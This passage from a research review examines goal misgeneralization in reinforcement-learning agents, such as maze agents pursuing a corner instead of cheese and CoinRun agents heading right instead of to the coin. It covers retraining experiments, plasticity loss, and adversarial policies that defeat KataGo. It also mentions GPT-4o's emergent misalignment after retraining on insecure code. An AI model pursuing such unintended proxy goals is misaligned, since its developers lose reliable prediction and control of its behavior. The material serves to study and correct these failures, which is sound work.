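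*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives a stricter standard, under which a goal-directed policy would need to adapt to new circumstances and would likely need to select actions internally by their consequences. None of the experiments here shows that an agent selects actions this way. A network that does might find new ways to reach its goal when the old ones stop working, while a network that has only learned a set of habits would probably fail. If so, the difference matters even if the two behave the same in every test so far.

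MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead build on Dennett's view that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps predict behavior. They measure how much it helps. For a possible goal $U$, let $\pi_\beta$ be a policy that pursues it with a reliability set by $\beta$. The score compares the best such policy with random guessing among $k$ actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

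If a mouse makes one choice between left and right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choice has an average log probability of −0.50. A 50/50 guess has −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

On the training mazes, the cheese and the corner would predict the mouse's path equally well and get the same score. Researchers can tell the two goals apart only by moving the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals could differ from spurious ones by continuing to predict behavior when the situation changes, but they leave this idea to future work.

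Their measure also shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. Any policy that always makes the same move in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those moves, so even the simplest reflex counts as fully goal-directed. To avoid this, researchers have to decide in advance to look only at outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. But if they leave out the right outcome, a policy with a clear goal can appear to have none.

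Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. A more detailed goal always exists that fits the same behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

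These arguments count against the claim that an agent has one true goal, but they are less of a problem for the experiments, because two descriptions that fit the same training behavior can imply different behavior elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues raised the possibility that the *CoinRun* agent was heading for a tall wall, and the test with the permeable wall ruled this out for the actor. In the color study, many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, which ruled out "yellow things" as their goal. Each test leaves many finer descriptions open, but it gives developers the information they need, a better prediction of what the agent will do next.

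### Training that separates the goals

The fixes that worked all put the agent in situations where pursuing the unintended goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. In *CoinRun*, moving some of the coins did this. In *Monster Gridworld*, longer episodes did it without any change to the levels or the reward. For the agent that follows its partner, its developers propose training with a wider range of partners, so that following is sometimes a mistake.

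Situations that separate the intended goal from the alternatives have to come up often enough in training, and the agent has to lose enough reward in them, to change what it does. The 25-step agents received reward for apples and none for shields through billions of steps, but they so rarely saw a world without monsters that collecting shields remained nearly as good as the intended behavior. In the maze where the cheese was confined to a small region, going to the corner was also only slightly worse than the intended behavior. General variety can't replace these situations, since the cheese agent learned to go to the corner despite having seen 100,000 different mazes.

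Armstrong's group reached a similar result without a reward signal from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 *CoinRun* levels with the coin in random places and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. Their company's proprietary algorithm used these images to produce two guesses about what had earned reward in training: the coin and the right end of the level. A person could pick the right guess by comparing one image for each, which provides one bit of information. After 100,000 more steps of training with that guess as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels, up from 59.13%. When it instead pursued the average of the two guesses, which required no human input, it got the coin in 65.42%.

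The extra training was only one two-thousandth as long as the original 200 million steps. Shah's definition suggests that a skill was already present if a little tuning brings it out. If so, the agent could already do much of what reaching the coin requires. The person had to supply very little, but only because the new levels separated the coin from the right end. In the original levels, the coin was at the right end, so images of the two would have shown the same place.

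These experiments don't show how often agents learn the wrong goal when nobody is trying to cause it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since they designed many of their examples to fail. They propose taking features that stay fixed in training, varying each one in testing, and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a start on this by testing agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, and examines whether their training can predict what they will pursue.

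## Experiments on retraining an agent that already has a goal

The agents described so far started from random weights and were trained on only one goal. GPT-4o, by contrast, was already an assistant when Betley's group retrained it. The nearest equivalent for an agent trained from scratch is a second stage of training that rewards the same network for pursuing a new goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained many agents to each find one object in 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze every episode. Each agent's object has a fixed color (red, blue or black) and shape (cross, plus, ring or diamond), which makes 12 possible goals. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for every other step.

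The researchers first trained one agent on each goal, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For a later analysis, they added 190 agents whose training included a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298.

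To find out what an agent had come to prefer, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair. With a new color, green, and two new shapes added for testing, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs.

The 108 agents were fairly consistent in choosing between two objects, even though they had only ever seen one object at a time. The researchers gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

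### What the first goal leaves behind

One agent first learned to reach a blue diamond and was then retrained to reach a red cross. After the second stage it valued crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal likewise scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

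When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the red cross by going for red things, so it gained little by learning about crosses. For the same reason, the order of the stages made a large difference when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

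Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned that food follows a tone will learn little about a light that later comes on with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. Brown and Young point out that their account of the maze agents closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which explains blocking in animals.

### Simulating an agent's values

The network in these experiments has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces them with ten hidden numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change those. Let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for every other feature. The object's value to the agent is

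$$v = \phi\cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ sets how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)=e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

Each simulated stage increases the quantity

$$J=\sigma(v)+\tau\,h(\sigma(v))$$

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. In the second, $h$ is entropy, which is highest when the agent is as likely to reach the goal as not, and $\tau$ controls how much this counts. Without the second term, the goal's value would rise forever. With it, $J$ is highest at $v=1/\tau$, so training raises the goal's value to that target and then stops. If a stage runs until it gets there, the hidden numbers change from $w_0$ to

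$$w = w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value. Geometrically, the formula is a projection, because training moves the ten numbers to the nearest setting that gives the goal its target value. Training therefore leaves the rest of what the agent learned earlier in place.

An invented example shows how this produces blocking. Suppose $S$ gives shapes a weight of 2 and colors a weight of 1, with no effects between features. The target is 4 and all values start at 0, so the gap is 4. For a red cross, $S^T\phi$ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The hidden numbers are then 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for red and 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 for cross. Applying the weights again gives red a value of 0.8 and cross a value of 3.2.

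Now the agent trains on a black cross. Its shape alone is already worth 3.2, so the gap is only 0.8. Black gains 0.8/5 = 0.16, and cross gains four times as much, 0.64.

| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross as well | After the black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Cross | 3.2 | 3.84 | 3.2 |

The color black ends up with a fifth of the value it would have had without the first stage. A red cross is now worth 4.64 and a black cross 4, so the agent, given both, would still choose the red one about 65% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the black one.

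If the second goal were a black ring, it would start with a value of 0, so black would gain the full 0.8 and ring the full 3.2. The red cross would keep its value of 4, the same as the new goal's. Because the second stage never includes a red cross, the agent never loses reward by going for one.

### How well the simulation predicts

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all 298 agents and compared the method with simpler versions. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, and a loss of 0 means a perfect prediction.

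| Method | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's first goal clearly matters, since predictions from the last stage alone are much worse. The order of the stages matters much less, and a version of the method that ignores order predicts almost as well. Order matters more in the harder test, where the method has to predict two-stage agents without having seen any. The best loss, 0.151, leaves room for improvement, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices reach 0.125 when an object's value is assumed to be the sum of its features' values, and 0.092 without that assumption.

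The experiment used one network design, one algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. Each agent had only one random seed. Since a new seed alone can change an agent's preference, a single case like the red diamond and the red cross is weak evidence. The averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Shape over color, or color over shape

In Brown and Young's one-stage agents, shape usually affected later choices more than color did. This seems to contradict Langosco and colleagues, whose agent was trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young relate their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, to classify objects by shape. But Langosco's agent also had a convolutional network, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

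The two results conflict less when each feature is considered separately. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and showed only a weak preference for diamonds. In the fitted model, the feature strengths are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, which is also the color of the walls. So a strong color can outweigh a weak shape. The thin line in Langosco's mazes was probably a weak shape, since shrinking the image often made it disappear.

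The color of the floor may also matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that on a black floor, an agent that relies on one color channel can miss a line of another color. Brown and Young's mazes contained black objects, so their floor can't have been black. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both look dark in the green channel, so an agent relying on that channel would treat them alike and seem to respond to shape. Changing the floor color and retraining the agents would test this explanation.

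### When early training hinders later learning

Brown and Young describe their findings as consistent with earlier evidence that a network's first training can make it worse at learning afterward. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports such evidence. The researchers taught a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that, unlike PPO, stores its experience and keeps training on it. The algorithm normally updates the network once per step. In one run, they let it collect 100 steps of experience, updated the network 100,000 times on those steps, and then continued as usual. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

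An agent with nine updates per step learned poorly, but a fresh network given that agent's stored experience quickly approached the best possible performance, so the problem was in the original network rather than the experience. Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset part or all of the network at regular intervals and kept the stored experience. This raised the average score across the middle half of runs from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games and from 501 to 656 on a set of robot tasks. Resets alone may not be enough. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) points out that old experience still dominates what the new network trains on.

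Stored experience can't explain any such effect in the maze agents, which trained with PPO. But PPO agents can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) had agents collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Each round of training used 100 new mazes from the same generator. Agents that kept their weights from round to round ended up doing worse than agents that started every round from random weights, even though the earlier mazes were good practice for the later ones.

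Another version of the experiment kept the old mazes and added the new ones. Earlier training then helped agents somewhat on the training mazes, but they did worse on unseen mazes than agents that had started over. The loss of plasticity tended to occur alongside large weights and "dead" units, which always output zero. Methods that kept the weights small or close to their starting values worked best. Resetting only the last layer, which had helped Nikishin's Atari agents, did not work here.

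The loss can be more severe when the tasks differ more. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had an agent play five Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames per visit. It did fairly well the first time it played each game, but in most games it learned more slowly on each return and eventually stopped improving. When the researchers rotated through variants of a single game, they found clear evidence of this decline in only one of three games, *Breakout*. In *Freeway*, the agent recovered faster on its return and did better than before.

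Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) treats it as the same phenomenon as primacy bias, with an unknown cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms mathematically, but Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still say the causes have not been clearly identified. They also found that in PPO the loss depends on how much randomness the policy adds to its actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that in simulated robots the loss was most pronounced early in training.

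Blocking can occur in the maze agents without any loss of plasticity. A network that could no longer learn would do badly at its second task, but Brown and Young's example agents recovered quickly after the goal changed, and some showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already valued. In the simulation, the ten hidden numbers can change as easily in the second stage as in the first. The agent learns little about the new feature because it already earns most of the reward without it. Restoring plasticity wouldn't remove this cause, but changing the training levels might. For example, adding red objects that give no reward would force the agent to learn about crosses to find the red cross.

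### Keeping a goal, losing a skill

Retraining can also make an agent worse at what it learned first. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, trained an agent on the part of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that begins at Room 7, then trained it on the whole game from the first room. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. The rate rose with practice but didn't return to its original level.

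The same happened with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall. The agent could already do the last two tasks, but it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up doing no better than an agent trained from scratch. When Wołczyk and colleagues had the agent keep rehearsing its old responses to old situations, it completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. Rehearsal also prevented the loss in Room 7.

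These agents forgot whole skills, while Brown and Young's agents kept preferences they no longer needed. One likely reason for the difference is that Brown and Young's agents had to find their way through the same kind of maze in both stages, so the second stage kept exercising most of what they had learned in the first. The robot arm's first two tasks gave it no practice with bolts or walls. The second maze stage was also short, at 3 million steps, and Brown and Young didn't test whether the old preferences would survive a much longer one.

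Large pretrained networks can forget much less. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tasks one after another to robot-control models that had already trained on large collections of robot data. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points, and sometimes rose. This required a large network, a technique called LoRA that confines each change to a small set of added weights, and reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 11.4 with a network of 12 million weights, to 40.9 without LoRA, and to 78.7 with imitation.

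Hu and colleagues also pretrained the small network to roughly the same starting performance, so this comparison shows an effect of size rather than pretraining. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) likewise finds that early training hinders later learning more in smaller models. Brown and Young's network is smaller than any of these. Imitation also matters for the comparison with GPT-4o, which learned from examples too. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, in both language models and simulated robots, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while training on examples caused substantial forgetting.

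Pretraining can also cause a primacy effect. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a pretrained model may represent rare kinds of examples poorly, and the model then explores them too little during reinforcement learning to correct this.

### How far retraining spreads

In emergent misalignment, GPT-4o's new training changed its answers to unrelated questions. The closest effect in the maze agents is what Brown and Young call feature confusion, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. Removing feature confusion from their model of the agents' choices made its predictions worse, raising the loss from 0.151 to 0.177.

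If all values start at zero, the projection formula with the fitted matrix implies that training on a red diamond gives a green circle about 13% as much value as the diamond, although the two share neither color nor shape. It also implies that training on a red ring lowers the value of a green cross by about 21% of what the ring gains. Visual resemblance could explain the first effect, since a circle and a diamond are both solid shapes and each fills a square of only 16 by 16 pixels, but the second effect is harder to explain that way.

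Agents that had trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object. But Brown and Young averaged over all features, including those each agent had trained on, so an agent with four rewarded features would score higher than one with two even if training hadn't changed how either treated unfamiliar objects. The result therefore does not establish that varied training made agents more willing to pursue objects in general.

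The tests recorded only which object, if any, an agent reached. They can't show whether a new goal also changed a separate habit, such as how directly the agent moves. Nor can they show whether it changed how the agent behaves near a hazard, because these mazes have no hazards. The forgetting experiments do show changes in situations that the new training didn't include. For example, practice in the early rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* changed what the agent did in Room 7. But that agent only got worse at the game, whereas GPT-4o remained competent.

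## What large game-playing and robotic agents show

Researchers can train hundreds of the maze agents, changing one thing at a time, but the best-known agents trained from scratch cost too much for that. Their developers usually completed only one or two full training runs, seldom with a comparison run that differed in a single respect. The projects that became famous are also the ones that worked. Like case reports in medicine, these systems therefore show that a result is possible, but rarely what caused it or how often it would happen again.

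### Practice and reward

Three systems from 2017 to 2019 are still the standard examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand in simulation and then ran the policy on a real one.

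| System | Experience | Reward | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | The result of the game | The rules |
| OpenAI Five | About 40,000 years of play | Winning, plus 20 other rewards and penalties | Scripts for buying items and some other choices |
| Robot hand | About 13,000 simulated years | Progress toward the next position, 5 points for reaching it, −20 for dropping the cube | A program that works out which faces to turn |

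AlphaZero's reward has no hand-made parts, such as points for capturing a piece. Its network looks at a position and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a forecast $v$ of the result. Before each move, the program uses the rules to simulate 800 continuations, guided by the network, and this search produces improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then reduces

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

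where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The first term improves the forecast, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search better, and so on. In 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

*Dota 2* is harder to learn from results alone, because each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game. Berner's group therefore used its knowledge of the game to choose extra rewards at the start. Destroying a barracks earned 6 points, more than the 5 for winning. The group reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour the barracks was worth about 1.3 points. These rewards were loosely modeled on potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee. In a small test without the extra rewards,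 the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed much more experience and played the early game less well.

One penalty shows how hard it is to tell which parts of a large system matter. At one stage, the five heroes always moved as a group along one of the map's three paths, giving up the resources on the other two. The developers assigned heroes to paths and penalized them 0.15 points for each second spent elsewhere. A later experiment found that the penalty had probably been unnecessary.

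### Practicing in a learned model

OpenAI Five trained on most of its data only once. Early in training, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. The agent therefore needed so many games partly because its training algorithm used each one inefficiently.

Dreamer, a family of algorithms that Murphy describes, learns more from the same experience. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on what it has seen. The policy then practices on sequences that this model generates, so it can get much more practice than it has had in the real environment.

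The third version, DreamerV3, was described in a 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and published in *Nature* in 2025. It learned over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch. A separate agent learned each task, and the preprint leaves learning a single world model across domains to future work. The number of tasks also doesn't measure how much experience each one took. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally. Dreamer is good evidence that an agent can learn with less practice than OpenAI Five had, but weaker evidence that it will learn reliably.

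### When the game changes

Silver's group never tested AlphaZero under altered rules. The closest test was a set of matches against Stockfish starting from 12 common human openings. AlphaZero won every match, but it had often played these openings against itself.

OpenAI Five did face new rules, because the company behind *Dota 2* kept releasing new versions with different items, abilities and maps. The developers retrained the agent each time, so they didn't measure how well an old policy coped with a new version. To avoid starting again, they used a method they call surgery, which ideally produces a new network $\hat\pi$ that initially behaves exactly like the old one:

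$$\hat\pi(o)=\pi(o)\quad\text{for every observation } o$$

When Berner and colleagues enlarged a layer, one kind of "surgery" on a network, they gave the connections into the new units random weights and the connections out of them weights of zero. The new units then had no effect until training changed the zero weights. They performed over twenty successful surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed.

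Afterward, the developers trained a fresh network, Rerun, on the final version only. It needed about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the original agent. Surgery had preserved the original agent's skill at each step, but that agent still stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached. This resembles the small experiments in which early training hindered later learning. However, the comparison involves only one run of each, and Rerun also benefited from settings the developers had spent ten months finding.

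The order of learning also mattered. When Rerun could buy an item called Divine Rapier from the start, its play could get steadily worse, and it improved again when the developers banned the item. The original agent, which met the item late in training, did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because its heroes had by then learned to share all rewards as a team.

### When the body changes

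A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so a policy can learn to depend on details that are true only in simulation. Domain randomization varies those details during training, in the hope that the policy will handle the real world as one more variation.

The effect of randomization is clearest in the separate vision network that estimates the cube's orientation for the hand. When trained without randomization, this network was off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. When trained with varied lighting, colors and camera positions, it was off by 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

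For the policy, Akkaya and colleagues varied physical properties such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube. Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months in an earlier project, so they automated it:

1. Every property starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The program picks one property at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other properties from their own ranges.
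3. The policy tries the task in this simulation, and the program records how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough attempts at that end of the range, the program averages the results. If the average is high, it moves that end outward by a fixed step. If the average is low, it moves the end back in.
5. Meanwhile, the policy trains on simulations drawn from all the current ranges, which get wider as it improves.

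By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (on Earth it is 9.8), and the cube weighed between 36 and 158 grams. The researchers summarize the variety in one number:

$$H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of properties, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the two ends of the range for property $i$. For the cube task, $H$ was at most −0.569 when the ranges were set by hand and 0.479 for the best policy. The difference is at least 1.048, and $e^{1.048}$ is about 2.9, so the typical range was at least about 2.9 times as wide for the best policy.

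They compared the methods on a simpler task, turning a block to up to 50 target positions in a row:

| Ranges | Average targets reached in simulation | Average targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are a rare controlled comparison at this scale, since only the ranges differed. Scores in simulation did not predict how badly the first policy would do on the real hand. However, each row covers only one policy and ten attempts with the real hand.

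The evidence from the cube is just as limited. The best policy finished a full scramble, which takes 43 moves, in two of ten attempts and got at least halfway in six. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. These attempts also relied on sensors inside the cube. When the system estimated the cube's state from camera images alone, the hand never finished a full scramble.

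Even a successful transfer can be fragile. A policy from the earlier project once averaged 18.8 block positions, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it on their updated equipment. They attribute the drop to changes they had since made to the hand and the simulation.

The new policy could adjust to some changes without further training. Its network has a memory, and in simulation it got faster during each trial, from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip of the cube to about 4 seconds for later ones. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through a trial, the hand failed much more often at first and then gradually less. A second network could predict from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The policy had apparently learned to infer properties of the hand and cube.

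Training had rewarded this ability, because the physics differed in every simulation. In Shah's experiment, by contrast, training had not rewarded the agent for learning when to stop following its partner.

### Walking robots in 2026

Humanoid robots now routinely run policies trained in simulation without further training. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for a robot with several gaits, after extensive domain randomization. The real robot can't measure its forward speed directly, so the policy has to infer it from recent observations. *RoboDreamer* (2026) describes an extra check that protects hardware from bad policies. The policy was trained in one simulator, then tested in a second, more realistic one before being moved to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid.

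A policy that runs on a robot without further training there can still require further work by people. When the developers in *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran their final policy on a G1, its ankles were too stiff, so they added randomly uneven ground to the simulation. For another robot, Atlas R1, they simulated random joint friction instead, because its ankle mechanism tends to stick. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that transfer to a miniature humanoid depended on an accurate model of the motors. The developers tuned this model by hand, and the robot was still slightly unstable when its joints moved fast.

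Researchers now also vary more than masses and friction. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which covers a humanoid with extra limbs, adds noise to every sensor reading and delays the robot's actions by up to 20 milliseconds.

Training a policy under more varied conditions can make it worse if it can't tell which conditions it is in. In a simulation from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid trained under many kinds of wind and gravity had to get up from the ground. It moved as if wind were blowing from a certain direction and lost its balance. Policies that could identify the current conditions from recent experience moved much like one trained only in those conditions.

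Some of these robots are not strictly trained from scratch. The *HuMBLE* policy learns its style from recorded human motion, and the *RoboDreamer* policy also follows reference motions. These policies provide evidence about how well a skill transfers to different physics, but little about which goals reward alone would produce.

### Opponents that self-play never produced

OpenAI Five trained only against current and past versions of itself, so human opponents were new to it. For four days in April 2019, the developers let anyone play against it online to see whether unusual strategies could beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 99.0% when the 3,140 games that people abandoned are excluded. The test used a version of the game with 17 of its 117 heroes, and four days gave people little time to look for weaknesses.

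A computer can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network for the response to any position. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

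Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. More search helps KataGo only partly. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same attack works on several other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer.

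This is a failure of capability, since nothing suggests that KataGo was pursuing anything other than winning, but its likely cause resembles that of many goal failures. A comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* suggests that KataGo judges whether stones are safe with a simple local rule that works in more than 99.9% of cases. If so, a correct rule would hardly have improved its results in self-play, much as going for the cheese would hardly have helped the maze agent in training.

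KataGo's developers responded by starting some self-play games from ring positions, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of games against the original attacker without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defense and two others by training new attackers:

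| Defense | Result against the original attacker | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never lost | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions searched per move |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then KataGo | Rarely lost | Lost 81% at 512 positions and 4% at 4,096; lost 42% to another attacker at 65,536 |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

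The first row refers to KataGo's May 2024 network, the newest that Tseng's group tested. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Most of the other successful attacks still used rings, but varied their size or the arrangement of stones inside. People can easily handle these variations once they understand the idea, whereas KataGo seems to have to learn many of them separately.

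The vision transformer has a different structure from a convolutional network but was also vulnerable. This counts against the explanation suggested by KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks are prone to learning local rules because they build up their view of the board from small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that always faces an equal opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore positions that neither would create. They haven't tested this directly, and they note that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

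Experiments on small games suggest that the weakness extends beyond Go. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to self-play agents in simple poker variants and other games. Removing well-chosen moves hurt the agents 2.2 times as much as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531 states. Longer training didn't restore their performance.

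An agent trained by self-play can therefore play far above human level in the positions that strong play produces, but below amateur level in positions only slightly different. A high average score is little evidence against such weaknesses, because ordinary opponents seldom find them.

The effects of retraining also spread much less in KataGo than in GPT-4o, since practice with some rings didn't reliably protect KataGo even against other rings. The comparison is loose because KataGo was learning a skill, while GPT-4o's retraining changed its disposition, and because KataGo's attackers were searching for cases where its defense failed.

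Defending KataGo against any one known attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenses. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, or training agents against a varied population of opponents, the method used to train the *StarCraft II* program AlphaStar.

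## The same task learned with and without human data

AlphaStar, unlike KataGo and OpenAI Five, began by imitating people. Researchers can measure the effect of human data by training two agents on the same task and giving the data to only one. The data could help the agent learn faster, or teach it habits that people can work with. It could also make a small correction change the agent's behavior more broadly, as training on the insecure code did with GPT-4o. Researchers have tested the effects on learning and on cooperation with people, but apparently not on how far a correction spreads.

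### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

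That score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the programs also differed in other ways. AlphaGo Zero had a newer type of network, and it used one network where AlphaGo used two. Each change added about 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

For a closer comparison, Silver's group trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves. It played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This comparison is also uneven, because the network trained on human games was not trained further through self-play.

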